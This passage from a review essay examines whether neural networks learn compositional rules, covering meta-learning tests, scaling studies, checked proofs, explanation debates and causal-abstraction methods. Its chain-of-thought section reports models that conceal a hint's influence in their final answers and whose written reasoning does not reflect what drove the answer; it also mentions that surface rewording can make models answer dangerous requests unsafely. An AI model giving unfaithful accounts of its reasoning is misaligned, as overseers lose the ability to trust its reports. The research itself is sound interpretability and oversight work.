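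Lake and Baroni tested 25 people and the network on the language above, which they had kept out of the network's training. Both saw 14 examples and answered ten questions. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network from the best of ten training runs was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers, and always right when they took its most likely answer.

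The network also made errors like people's, such as giving exactly one colour for each word. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had added such errors to the training answers at about the rate they saw in people.

On SCAN, Lake and Baroni created training episodes by swapping the meanings of words. A transformer trained on these episodes had an error rate of 0.22% on "jump", compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. But it failed on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question combines words in a way that its examples do not.

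*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar success, in which a network handled new pairings of colours and animals after meta-learning. Like people, the network did better when related examples came in blocks.

### Small changes to a rule

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that claim on the version of the network trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had found to be perfectly systematic.

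In the language above, the network could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it often failed when the first word was "dax" instead of "zup". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this question with every assignment of words to colours. The network gave the intended answer 46% of the time. Another 24% of its answers fitted a different but defensible reading of the question, and the other 30% fitted none. Shuffling the order of the examples raised the share of intended answers to 64%.

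Accuracy also depended on the new word's colour. With the examples in a fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when the colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A symbol-like rule for repeating and swapping colours should work equally well for both.

The researchers then changed "fep" to repeat a colour either once or nine times. In training, every function word had produced two to eight colours. The network could not learn either new meaning, and it failed even to reproduce the examples of the word in its own input. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included shorter and longer rules.

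Lake and Baroni's own condition predicts the failure at nine, because no training episode had such a rule. It does not predict the failure on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which uses familiar rules and a familiar number of words. Such gaps matter for the dispute because, according to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), contradicting Fodor and Pylyshyn would take a training method that reliably produced systematic networks, not just one such network. The network trained on these episodes did not reliably succeed.

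### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned rules:

| Level | What researchers do | What success would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Measure accuracy on new items produced in the same way as the training items | The network copes with new items of a familiar kind |
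| Behavioural | Vary the length, form and combination of rules one at a time | Its answers follow the rules under those changes |
| Grammar-level | Recover an explicit set of rules from the network's internal computations and check that they account for its answers | The network computes with those rules |

A repeat of Lake and Baroni's training reached 95.2% accuracy on new questions, but the benchmark mostly tests new words in familiar patterns. Of its 200 test languages, 178 combined three forms of function rule that had occurred together in training, and another 21 combined familiar forms in new ways. Only one contained a form of rule that the network had not seen in training.

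At the behavioural level, the researchers varied the length of the question while keeping the answer within eight colours:

| Words in the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% |
| 8 | 64.5% |
| 9 | 16.3% |
| 10 or more | Below 1% |

No training question had more than eight words, so Lake and Baroni's condition applies to the collapse in accuracy at nine words. Accuracy also fell between two and eight words, which is within the training range. Questions of two to four words made up 69% of training, and accuracy declined even when the researchers kept the language and its examples the same.

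The researchers also changed the rules themselves. When a rule paired a word pattern and an output pattern that were each familiar but had never occurred together in training, the network was right 95% of the time. When they changed something that had been constant in training, such as the position of the function word, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%, although the network saw just as many examples of the new rule. In another test, the examples together implied that "dax" means BLUE YELLOW. The network reproduced every example correctly but gave a single colour when asked for "dax" alone, because every colour word in training had meant one colour.

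### Two right steps and a wrong whole

Willkomm and colleagues' most telling test used two simple function words, which we can call "swap" and "join". "Swap" reverses the order of what stands on its two sides, and "join" keeps the order. Suppose "swap" applies after "join" wherever both occur, and the question is "dax swap wif join lug swap zup". With the colours from the earlier example, we can work it out in two steps:

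1. "Dax swap wif join lug" gives GREEN BLUE RED.
2. Swapping that with "zup" gives YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

The network answered none of the full questions of this form correctly. The researchers then asked for the inner part on its own and, in a separate question, for the last step with the inner result filled in. It got both right 98.8% of the time. On the full question, it usually answered as if "join" were another "swap", which would give YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED here. The network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers failed in the same way.

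This failure is hard to attribute to the test, because the number of words was within the training range, both rules had a familiar form, the network reproduced every example, and the examples determined the answer. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar patterns instead of working out and applying rules. Their conclusion fits the behaviour, but the network may be able to apply each rule and only fail to chain them without writing down the intermediate result, which the separate questions supplied. Letting it write that result before the answer would help decide between these explanations.

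Willkomm and colleagues did not attempt the grammar-level test. They note that research on how such networks work internally has so far covered circuits for single tasks, not a whole grammar.

### Scale and coverage

All these failures come from small networks. Lake and Baroni's has about 1.4 million parameters. Larger networks trained on better data might not have this problem.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied this with multilayer perceptrons in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each task was a function built by adding together a few parts from a fixed set, and the network received an input and a description of which parts the task used. Choosing six parts from 32 gives 906,192 combinations, so a network that memorised each one would need enormous capacity. The researchers prove that a network can instead handle all combinations with a number of units that grows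 only in proportion to the number of parts.

In the experiments, larger networks trained on more tasks generalised to combinations they had never seen, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This held whether the researchers described a task by listing its parts, by writing a sentence, or only by giving examples.

Networks generalised worse when the training tasks left out a part, or when some parts appeared only with one another and never with the rest. SCAN's "jump" test has the second problem, because its training set never combines "jump" with anything else. Rare parts also caused errors, probably because a network can memorise the few cases in which they occur.

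Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion about images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Training on more varied combinations helped networks generalise to new ones, but more data alone did not.

Redhardt and colleagues also found that, in networks that generalised, a linear probe could identify which parts a task used from the activations. In networks that failed to generalise, the deeper layers had lost this information, even when the input stated the parts. The probe result does not show that the successful networks used this information. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but the researchers leave open when training is certain to find them.

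### When is a combination new?

A combination of functions can look new but be equivalent to one the network saw in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. One function sorts the letters, and another returns the most frequent one. Applied to "banana", they give "a" in either order. Because both orders compute the same function, a network trained on one can pass a test on the other without combining anything.

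The researchers compared networks trained to give only the final answer with networks trained to write the result of each function. In one of their several sets of functions, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random table, so no two sequences did the same thing. On unseen sequences of these functions, the answer-only networks scored zero, even when the sequence had only two, while the networks that wrote each step were nearly perfect.

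On sequences of functions such as sorting, the answer-only networks' accuracy depended on how many test sequences did the same thing as a training sequence. They got 4% right when none did and 70% when all did. Many reported successes of such networks may therefore come from the design of the test.

Even the networks that wrote out the steps got worse when functions appeared in positions where they had rarely or never been in training, and they did well only on sequences about as long as those in training. This agrees with Redhardt and colleagues' finding about coverage.

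Larger networks also show the equivalence effect. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of programs. Its accuracy improved substantially on functions when the training data included a different program that did the same thing, but only slightly on other functions.

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained a transformer with 88 million parameters on 30 million puzzles, each of which required turning one grid of numbers into another by moving rows, columns and blocks. It solved 79.6% of a held-out test. It solved only 55.3% of puzzles designed so that moves often cancel or hide one another's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third of these. Accuracy also dropped on puzzles whose solutions were no longer than those in training, so solution length alone does not explain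 the drop.

### Are people any better?

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that critics hold networks to a standard that people do not meet. People's knowledge of a subject distorts their judgments of whether an argument is valid, and people lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks are comparable to people in combining familiar parts and producing new structures when researchers judge both by the same empirical standards. For example, about two thirds of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

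On their view, symbolic systems describe the problems that minds have to solve, and neural networks describe how minds approximately solve them. They accept that a gap remains. For instance, changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make language models respond unsafely to dangerous requests.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that an ability can be systematic even if it is used inconsistently. If someone stumbles over a sentence about a man called Bill because they have bad memories of him, we would not conclude that they lack a rule for such sentences. So the question is whether a network's errors are lapses in applying a rule or signs that it has no rule. Errors that depend on whether a word means yellow or green, or that appear exactly where training stopped, look more like a missing rule. But we do not know how people would do on these tests, because Lake and Baroni's participants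 learned only one language, and neither Goodale and Mascarenhas nor Willkomm and colleagues tested people on their new questions.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

The largest language models now produce results that look very different from these failures. In 2026, Claude, Anthropic's language model, converted the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step.

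In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis*, more than 175,000 modules of the formal proof passed checks that included two independent verifiers. In December, Anthropic released a computer-checked counterexample, found by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal proof from scratch, and three independent checking programs all accepted it.

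A Lean checker works like the Classical machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. If it has "P" and "if P then Q", it accepts "Q", whatever P and Q stand for. A proof that passes therefore applies rules correctly at every step, and the answers to open problems could not have come from memory. This is much stronger evidence of rule-governed behaviour than any benchmark score in this section. It also counts against Willkomm and colleagues' suggestion that the scale of training data may mask large language models' inability to follow structure, at least if that inability is supposed to limit what systems built around such models can do.

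The proofs are much weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, because the model works with a proof checker and external text. If each line of the Fermat proof had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, its 13 million lines would contain about 1,300 errors, and the checker would reject the proof. A system that can try again after each rejection can produce a flawless proof even if the model makes many mistakes. The text also stores definitions and intermediate results, so the model does not have to keep them in its activations.

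However, a checker only rejects invalid steps. The model has to propose the steps, and random proposals would almost never produce a long proof, so it must have learned a great deal about which steps follow from which. It could have learned this as variables and rules like those in a program, as many narrower habits that cover most cases, or as a mixture of the two, and a finished proof would look the same in each case.

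### What is missing

The evidence on behaviour has three gaps:

- People have not taken the tests on which the small networks failed, so nobody can say whether the errors are human-like.
- The tests by Goodale and Mascarenhas and by Willkomm and colleagues use networks with about 1.4 million parameters. Comparable tests of frontier models would have to use combinations that compute something new, and their training data is mostly unknown.
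- Published proofs show what a system achieved with a checker and many attempts. They do not give the rate at which the model applies a rule correctly at the first attempt, or how that rate changes with the content.

A guarantee would need more than good behaviour:

- Redhardt and colleagues' proof that a compact general solution exists would need a companion proof that training finds it.
- The known coverage conditions apply to artificial tasks whose parts the researchers chose. For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the parts, so nobody can check whether the training data meets the conditions.
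- He and Wu's guarantee depends on a built-in tape-like memory, and ordinary transformers have nothing comparable.

The mechanism is the least understood of the three:

- Nobody has recovered a complete set of rules from a trained network's computations and shown that it accounts for the network's answers, including its mistakes.
- In the "swap" and "join" test, we do not know whether the network fails to compute the inner result, computes it too late, or computes it and does not use it. Copying activations between the separate questions and the full one could distinguish these cases.
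- The checks on Claude's proofs examine the text of the proofs, not the activations that produced it.

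## Is compositional representation necessary for explanation?

A computer-checked proof shows that its conclusion follows, but not how the model found the steps. Whether it counts as an explanation depends on what we want explained. People use the word for at least three things, which we can separate by imagining a neural network that turns down a loan application:

- An **input explanation** identifies what in the input made the difference. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.
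- A **mechanistic explanation** describes the rule or the steps that led from the application to the refusal.
- A **justification** gives reasons that a person can check, such as evidence that people with this income and these debts often fail to repay.

In *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz similarly distinguishes not understanding a model's inner workings from not knowing how it derived a given output and why we should accept it. Some critics of neural networks make the much stronger claim that nobody can explain a system at all unless it represents things compositionally.

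### Why a changed income explains and a changed pixel doesn't

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) starts from a puzzle about counterfactual explanations, such as the £45,000 example. These come from searching for the smallest change to the input that would change the network's output. Applied to photographs, the same search produces adversarial examples, images with a change too small for people to notice that the network confidently mislabels. The loan result helps us understand the decision, but the altered photograph makes the network more puzzling, even though the mathematics is identical.

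Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2018, gave two reasons why these differ from adversarial examples. Adversarial searches usually spread tiny changes over many pixels, and the altered images don't correspond to possible situations. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, yet it explains nothing, and altered images still fool networks after someone prints and photographs them.

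They argue that the things that change must mean something to the person asking for the explanation. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel has no bearing on whether a picture shows a building. They conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics".

Browne and Swift use "semantics" to mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for, which can hold to different degrees. A hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably goes with whiskers. If all units had such meanings, we could say that a network labelled an image "building" because its hubcap unit was at 0.32, and that it would have labelled the image "car" if the unit had been at 0.87. Researchers had found a unit that responds to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Browne and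 Swift think researchers must either find meanings in the hidden layers or concede defeat.

This argument is convincing for input explanations, but they only need meaningful terms, not compositional representations. The loan example works because the inputs have meanings, whatever happens inside the network. A single label such as "hubcap" is also enough, even without parts.

### Saba's argument that networks cannot be explained

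The AI researcher Walid Saba recommends conceding defeat. In an article for Communications of the ACM, he argues as follows:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible composition, which lets us recover the parts from the whole.
3. Composition in neural networks cannot be inverted.
4. Therefore, nobody can explain a neural network.

On this view, explaining a result means working back to what produced it. Saba's example is a unit that multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, giving an output of 0.87. Inputs of 0.9 and 1.4 with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.45 + 0.42 = 0.87, but infinitely many other sets of four numbers also give 0.87.

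The example lets all four numbers vary, but a trained network's weights are fixed and known. Even with weights fixed at 0.5 and 0.3, the output doesn't determine the inputs, since 0.9 and 1.4 give 0.87 and so do 1.5 and 0.4. But other units usually receive the same inputs. A second unit with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 would output 0.74 for the first pair and 0.46 for the second. Together, the two units' outputs determine the inputs exactly.

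Whole language models seem to preserve their input in this way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard assumptions about how training starts and proceeds, a transformer almost surely gives different hidden states to any two different prompts. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two alike. They also recovered prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one produces the recorded state, then repeats this for each later token. It needs the states at every position, and no efficient method yet exists that uses only the last state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the general point that the problem has a single correct answer, which is hard to compute.

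This contradicts Saba's third premise, at least for the input text. But a computation can be invertible and still unexplained, because recovering the prompt doesn't show why the model answered as it did.

A computation can also be explicable without being invertible. The number 21 doesn't reveal whether it came from 3 × (5 + 2) or 20 + 1. We can explain a symbolic program's answer only because the program keeps a record, such as a tree showing that it added 5 and 2 and then multiplied by 3. Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, argues that explanation requires either an invertible computation or a stored "semantic map" of it, and his later article, *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, gives the computation graph as an example of such a map. But a neural network has a computation graph too. Engineers can save every activation in a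 run, and training works backwards through this record to adjust the weights. The network's record lacks labels, though, so it contains entries like "unit 41435 = 0.87" instead of "add 5 and 2".

Saba credits the second premise to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but they accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, and unbinding can recover every part of a tensor product exactly. So even if semantics required invertible composition, it wouldn't follow that every network lacks it. A unit that responds reliably to sports balls has semantics in Browne and Swift's sense, so that sense doesn't require composition. Saba's argument therefore depends on "semantics" meaning something more demanding in the second premise than in the first.

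In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba also argues that a system that learned arithmetic from examples can only look up similar cases, so it can't explain why 3 × (5 + 2) is 21 or reliably evaluate expressions unlike those in its training. Exoo and colleagues' small transformer is a counterexample to the claim about explanation, since it learned from examples and they could still explain how it adds. It is weaker evidence against the claim about unfamiliar expressions, because the new sums it solved contained only familiar numbers.

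### Many ways to take a vector apart

A weaker version of Saba's conclusion holds, because a record of activations isn't already divided into meaningful parts. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, we can describe this state as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), where each unit is a separate feature, or as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), where each feature involves both units. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description. Browne and Swift note that meaningful features may lie along any direction, not just along single units, which makes the search for them "essentially infinite".

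Saba calls such decomposition undecidable, but a problem is undecidable only if no algorithm can solve it in every case. The difficulty here is that there are infinitely many possible answers, which evidence can narrow. We can test which description predicts the effects of changing the network, as causal abstraction does. Several descriptions may still fit, just as several different automata fitted Omlin and Giles's training strings.

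Mechanistic explanation is therefore difficult in practice, but it has not been proven impossible. Compositional structure would still make it much easier. If a network applies one addition step to all pairs of numbers, researchers have to describe that step only once. If it instead learns a separate response for each pair, an accurate description may be as long as the list of pairs, and understanding one response does not help explain the next.

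### Can explanations do without symbols inside the model?

Many researchers don't expect to find symbols inside networks, or see any need for them. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun write that deep learning aims for a system that uses symbols correctly in the world, not one that manipulates them internally. They are discussing intelligence, but we can extend the idea to explanation. If people mainly need to understand a system's decisions, we can study those decisions.

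The loan is the best case for this view. An auditor who can run the network but knows nothing about its internals can vary the income and find where the answer changes. The result has three of the features identified in Tim Miller's survey of research on everyday explanation. It contrasts the refusal with an acceptance, selects a few causes instead of listing them all, and suits the person who asked. It can also expose a bad decision. If changing only an applicant's race changes the answer, we have learned something important, even though it gives us no reason to accept the decision.

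When several changes would each reverse the refusal, such as a higher income or smaller debts, the auditor has to choose which to report. One applicant's result doesn't show how the network treats others. The method fails when the inputs are pixels, unless something else supplies meaningful features.

The need for justification also varies. Browne and Swift point out that we can check a predicted house price against the sale, but a bank's decision to reject a loan applicant prevents anyone from seeing whether the applicant would have repaid. According to Saba, LeCun has called explainability "not necessary" and sometimes counterproductive. That view is easier to accept for house prices than for loans.

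### What symbolic methods deliver

Other researchers try to add symbols to networks or derive them from networks. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies of such methods, published between January 2017 and June 2025:

| Approach | Studies | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: fit rules or a decision tree to a trained network | 79 | A readable imitation of the network | Short rule sets miss cases, and long ones are unreadable |
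| Injection: train a network to respect given rules | 71 | Behaviour that follows the rules more closely | Compliance doesn't reveal how the network reaches its answers |
| Hybrid: make rules, programs or named concepts part of the computation | 123 | A trace of the symbolic steps behind each answer | The neural parts stay opaque, and some versions lose a little accuracy |

Extraction might produce the rule "if age is over 60 and the patient smokes, then the risk is high". The rule describes the network only as well as it reproduces the network's outputs, and researchers may have to extract it again when the data changes. Omlin and Giles found a related problem when their smallest automata were right on strings that the network got wrong.

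Rule injection usually adds a penalty to training. The network minimises L + λ·R, where L measures its errors on the task, R measures how badly it breaks the rules, and λ sets how much the rules count. A larger λ enforces the rules more strictly but can reduce accuracy if they are incomplete or wrong. A penalty only discourages violations, so designers have to build a rule into the network's structure to guarantee that it holds.

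Hybrid systems come closest to what Saba wants. For example, a network could read a doctor's notes and mark the patient's symptoms, and a program could then add two points for fever and one for a cough and raise an alarm at two points. The trace "fever, two points, alarm" is an exact mechanistic explanation of the program's part, but it doesn't explain why the network marked "fever", which may be a mistake. In systems that pass named concepts from one part to another, the signal for a concept may also carry other information that the later part uses, so the concept's name may not fully describe what that part is using.

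Interest has shifted towards building symbols into networks. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–mid-2025, the review's count of extraction studies fell from 37 to 35, while injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69. Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form alone doesn't make an explanation understandable. Size, wording and links to familiar concepts matter too, and few of the studies tested their explanations on people. So there is less evidence that these methods help people understand a network than the number of methods suggests.

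### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which are compositional and readable. If the text accurately described how the model reached its answer, it would be an ideal explanation. Researchers call such reasoning faithful.

In one test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

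A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are summaries that leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes this test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for certain words can mislead, since a text may mention a hint that didn't influence it. As Miller's point about selection implies, an explanation can leave something out without being false. But if the hint changed the answer, the omission matters to anyone who wants an input explanation. The measurements are also uncertain. In other work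 by Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A second kind of test asks whether the answer depends on the text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led the model Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer:

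| Questions | Accuracy without tampering | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The types of error differed between the sets, so Jia and Mu also compared the same type of error across both. Changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on hard multi-step arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics. As in the icosahedron experiment, text seems to matter most when the model can't do the task without it. If this holds for larger models, their written reasoning on any given task will become less informative as they get better at that task.

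Even when editing a reasoning step changes the answer, the model may not have relied on that step when it wrote the text itself. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore patched activations during the model's own reasoning, choosing each patch to switch the answer to a particular alternative. Editing the text had suggested that 88.2% of the steps were faithful, and patching gave a figure 11.4 points lower. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, patching gave only 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on problems with two linked steps to 30% on problems with six. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, likewise found that the overlap between the concepts active in a model's reasoning and in its direct answer poorly predicted whether removing those concepts would affect the answer.

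Readers also can't reliably tell from the text which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning before and after each step and let it continue 50 times from each point. They measured a step's importance by the change in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps suggested in similar words that there might be an error. One changed nothing, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that judged the steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible. Special training helped them a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but only a little when it ended in a right one.

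For many problems, the reasoning steps may explain little about how a model reaches its answer. When Du and colleagues switched on the longer "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses in which the right answer was more likely than not from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from these responses, not from ones in which the model found the answer while reasoning. These models are small, however, and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

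How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the reader needs the reasoning for. A mathematician reading a computer-checked proof needs a justification, and the proof is equally good however the model found it. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination can't rely on the model's written reasons, because the model could mention only income and still have based its decision on race. Changing the recorded race and running the model again is a better test, and it doesn't require symbols inside the network. But it would miss a model that infers race from the applicant's postcode. To detect that, an auditor would have to vary many more inputs or find out what the network computes from the postcode.

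## How can one test that a network uses a given symbolic variable?

An auditor who suspects that a network infers race from a postcode might train a linear probe to predict race from the network's activations. Even if the probe succeeded, that would not show that the network uses this information. The same is true of a probe that finds a symbolic variable, such as a running total.

### A number that the output ignores

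*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small network that adds three digits, a, b and c. Its first hidden unit computes a + b, its second computes a + b + c, and its third computes c. The output copies the second unit. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit's value does not change the answer.

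Trained language models also contain such leftovers. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B texts about a conference that runs from January 13 to March 13, and asked when an equally long period starting on May 13 would end. The model can reach July by adding the gap between January and March to May, or the gap between January and May to March. Its activations have a neat geometric arrangement for both gaps and for the one between March and May. Removing the part for January and March in the middle layers sharply reduced accuracy. Removing either of the other parts had little effect at any layer, so the model seems to use only the first route.

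### Swapping values

Causal abstraction provides a general test of whether a network uses a given variable. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a place in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the algorithm's answer as the matching change has on the network's answer.

One can test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results are predicted in advance. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network stores P = a + b and then adds c. Take 1 + 2 + 3 as the base run and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source run. In the algorithm, replacing the base run's P (3) with the source run's P (9) changes the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If we have found where the network stores P, copying that activation from the source run into the base run should also give 12.

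| Network | Unit swapped | Base value | Source value | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output copies the second unit | First (a + b) | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Output copies the second unit | Second (a + b + c) | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Output adds the first and third units | First (a + b) | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Only the last network passes, but one match is weak evidence, because a network that stored b + c would also output 1 + 11 = 12. With 4 + 5 + 9 as the source, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, while a network that stored b + c would output 15.

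Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the share of predictions that come true, called interchange intervention accuracy. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The unused unit in the first row would score 6.7%, because a + b is the same in both runs for that share of pairs and the algorithm then predicts no change. To avoid such easy successes, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates from swaps that should change the answer.

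They applied the test to networks trained to classify how two sentences are logically related, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT, an early transformer language model, got 88.5% right, and an LSTM got 46.3%. The hypothesised algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step up the sentence's tree. For almost every phrase, they found a place in BERT and a sizeable set of examples for which all swaps between the examples had the predicted effect. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' objects nearly everywhere in BERT, but the swaps worked in only a few places.

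### Searching rotated subspaces

A variable may lie along a direction that involves many units, and swapping single units would then miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network that computes whether p and q are both true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The hidden units are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs.

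Suppose we guess that h₁ stores p. The base run has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source run has p = 1 and q = 1. Replacing p in the algorithm with its source value makes the answer "true". In the network, the same replacement changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "false" and the guess fails.

The two hidden units are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back recovers p as y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, and q as a second number. If we swap y₁ and rotate forward again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true", as predicted.

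Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts only the rotation, so that swaps in the rotated space give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. Directions that belong to no variable keep their values from the base run. The researcher chooses how many directions each variable gets, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number.

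In the main experiment, a small network received four objects and judged whether the first two and the last two had the same relation. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, and (A, B, C, C) as false. The natural algorithm has two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the first two objects are the same and one for whether the last two are. Assigning whole units to these variables gave a score of at most 73%, where chance is 50%. Distributed alignment search reached 100% in the first layer.

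A place in the network can get a perfect score for a variable without storing that variable itself. In the sum, a place that stored a and b separately would pass the test for P, because swapping both has the same effect as swapping their total. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched within the directions they had found for the equality of the first pair, to see whether part of them stored the first object's identity. Swapping a candidate for that identity scored 51%, so those directions seem to store whether the objects are equal but not the objects themselves. BERT gave the opposite result on a task that depends on whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The variable for this relation scored 100%, but its directions split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had stored the two words and worked out the relation in a later step.

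### When the map is too flexible

A rotation is one way to translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, a network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that every layer has some state leading to each output. Nikolaou and colleagues proved the first of these assumptions for transformers.

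Roughly, if every input has its own hidden state, a map can identify the input from its state, compute the algorithm's variables, and store each in its own coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the mixed coordinates into some hidden state that leads to the predicted answer. The map is then doing the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, a flexible map scored over 80% on an untrained network. The researchers also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bill found a mango. Bill gave it to". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score stayed near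 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

The obvious fix is to restrict the map to rotations. Rotations scored well on the large Pythia model only late in training, as the model's own ability improved. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify treating this as evidence that the model stores the variable linearly. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a rotation would miss. Researchers working on probes faced the same choice between simple and flexible methods and never settled it.

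Testing on new material is a more general safeguard. The flexible map scored low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the search for it. It had learned what to do with particular names, whereas a symbol-like variable should work with any name.

### Pathways the network does not use

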